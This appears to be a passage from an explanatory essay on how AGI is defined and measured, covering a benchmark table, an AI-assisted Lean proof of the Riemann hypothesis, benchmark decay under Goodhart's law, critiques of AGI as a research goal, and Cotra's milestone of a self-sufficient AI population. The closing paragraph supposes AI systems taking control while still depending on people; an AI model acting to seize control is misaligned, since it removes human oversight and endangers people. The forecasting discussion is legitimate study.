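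| Universal intelligence | Reward across all computable environments | Algorithmic IQ, anytime test | None for frontier models | A higher average over randomly generated environments | How well the system suits the real world |
| Objective and context | Good, adaptive decisions in a stated context | A profile of test results | Partial: the leader depends on the task | Good results soon after the objective or conditions change | Which objectives matter most |
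| Navigation | Reaching needed states despite obstacles | Search score *K*, Survival Game | None for frontier models | Finding a new route when the usual one is blocked | Whether the system has anything to lose |
| Efficient learning | New skill relative to prior knowledge and experience | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra, depending on the harness | Equal efficiency on open-ended tasks | Training before the test, and computation during it |
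| Economic value | Paid work of professional quality | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% for Fable 5.2 | More projects completed, especially expensive ones | Physical work, teamwork and actual use |

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that month that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

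The proof would barely change most of the readings in the table, although it is one of the greatest results in the history of mathematics. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in the AGI score, so it could not gain any. The proof belongs to the four professors' highest tier of evidence, revolutionary discoveries, which they don't require for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula includes mathematical research as one of infinitely many kinds of environment, so the proof would matter only if the same ability also earned more reward in others.

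Under the objective-and-context account, the result is excellent for the objective of finding a proof. What we can infer about Claude from it depends on the context, including how much computing power Claude used and how far Alpöge steered it. If a mathematician supplied the decisive idea, much of the credit belongs to the mathematician and Claude together rather than to Claude alone.

The navigational account fits mathematics well. A proof is a route from known statements to a new one, and the available moves are the rules of logic. Even if a proof took only 1,000 steps with ten options at each, a blind search would face 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. *K* would be enormous, but its exact value would depend on guesses about the number of steps and options. A system can also find a route without finding a short one. The original proof has 17 million lines, and a version posted five days later has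 76,000.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have memorised the answer, which is important under Chollet's definition. Gignac and Szodorai would count the proof as success at a novel goal. Chollet's definition also depends on how much prior knowledge and experience went into it, and nobody has measured either. Epoch AI's experiment on rediscovering a training method left open whether models can contribute to something new. The proof shows that they can, but it doesn't show how efficiently they learn in the process.

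The proof hardly counts by an economic measure, because few clients pay for pure mathematics. In the same month, Anthropic reported that its best public model failed 58.7% of freelance projects.

### One claim, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, June 2026) applies five families of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim to represent a common argument.

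The claim can hold under definitions based on task performance if the chosen tasks are broad enough. It remains undecided under economic definitions because there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers. On the Levels of AGI scheme, the systems were only "Emerging". The claim fails on the ability tests behind the AGI score because the models have poor long-term memory, and it fails under Chollet's definition because the best entry in a 2025 contest scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Aguilera Briones adds a sixth position, held by people who refuse to give a verdict because they think AGI has no single definition.

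The claim sounds stronger than it is because it combines parts of two definitions. It uses the ability tests' comparison with a well-educated adult, but it requires success only on "many" tasks, whereas those tests require a match across the whole range of abilities.

These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is out of date. Astra has since scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, though without the contest's limits on computing power, so the reason for the "no" under Chollet's definition has largely gone. The Remote Labor Index now provides some evidence for applying the economic definitions, and it suggests that today's systems do not yet meet them. The verdict based on ability tests stands only because there is no newer score.

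Aguilera Briones also rates how suitable each family of definitions is for settling public disputes, for example by whether it specifies a test and which humans it uses for comparison. He or she chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that others need to repeat the exercise. The most useful part may be a separate list of questions about who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. In September 2026, for example, Brockman certified his own company's product and Huang certified a customer's.

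### How a measure decays

A test score is useful because it usually correlates with an ability people care about. That correlation can weaken once developers try to raise the score, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a system's score is the sum of its general ability and its familiarity with the type of question. At first, system A has 40 points of ability and B has 60, and both have 5 points of familiarity, so B leads 65 to 45. A's developer then trains it on thousands of similar questions, which adds 30 points of familiarity. A now leads 75 to 65, although B still has more general ability.

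This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers try many changes and keep those that improve the score, and it is often easier to make a model familiar with a test's tasks than to make it more capable. Hong and colleagues compare the result to a school that teaches its pupils to pass a particular exam. They add that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so scores can rise much faster than a model's usefulness at work.

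Keeping the questions secret slows the decay. The Remote Labor Index, for example, withholds 230 of its 240 projects. But developers can still write or buy similar material, as ARC Prize suspects they did for its early puzzles.

How much training for a test undermines it depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a developer trained a model on thousands of freelance projects to raise its score on the Remote Labor Index, the model would probably get better at freelance work, which the index is meant to measure. Training on thousands of coloured-grid puzzles mainly makes a model better at those puzzles. Measures of efficient learning therefore need frequent replacement, while an economic measure can stay valid after a good deal of training as long as its projects still resemble the work that clients buy.

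### Should AGI remain the goal?

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that AGI is a poor goal as well as a poorly defined one. It describes six traps:

- Researchers appear to agree on a goal because they use the same word for different things.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that nobody can refute.
- Technical definitions hide social and political choices, such as which abilities are worth having.
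- Money, fashion and luck select goals that have little scientific merit.
- The promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what it is for.
- Excluding other disciplines and communities from the choice of goals comes to seem normal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace AGI with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They have doubts about ARC-AGI too, because they see it as one more benchmark for companies to compete on.

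Brockman and Huang's statements in September 2026 support their point about false agreement, since the two men used the same word without showing that they meant the same thing. Their case for abandoning the goal is less convincing. Ben Goertzel, another founder of AGI research, told Musser that in the 1990s people who talked about building thinking machines seemed crazy. The term AGI gave a small group of researchers a common aim when the field had lost its ambition. AI now has plenty of ambition and money, so this defence has weakened. But the goal Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest for researchers who want a unifying one, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is even harder to measure than AGI.

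People who forecast the risks of AI also want a definite milestone. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a self-sufficient population of AI systems as a milestone that avoids the word AGI. If every human suddenly died, these systems could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely. They would have to maintain power stations, repair buildings, mine quartz, manufacture chips and operate the robots that do all this. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

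Many people who say that AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. Cotra considers this an advantage, because it exposes a disagreement hidden by phrases like "most cognitive tasks". The milestone is also closer than any benchmark to the stronger form of the navigational account, since the systems would have to keep themselves going. Reaching it depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. A model able to run a power station doesn't count without robots to do the physical work.

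The milestone could come too late to serve as a warning, because Cotra accepts that AI systems might take control while they still depend on people for some physical work. Cotra also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether they still depend on people, and nobody can run the decisive test. But observers can list the steps in producing chips, electricity and robots, and record which steps still need a person.
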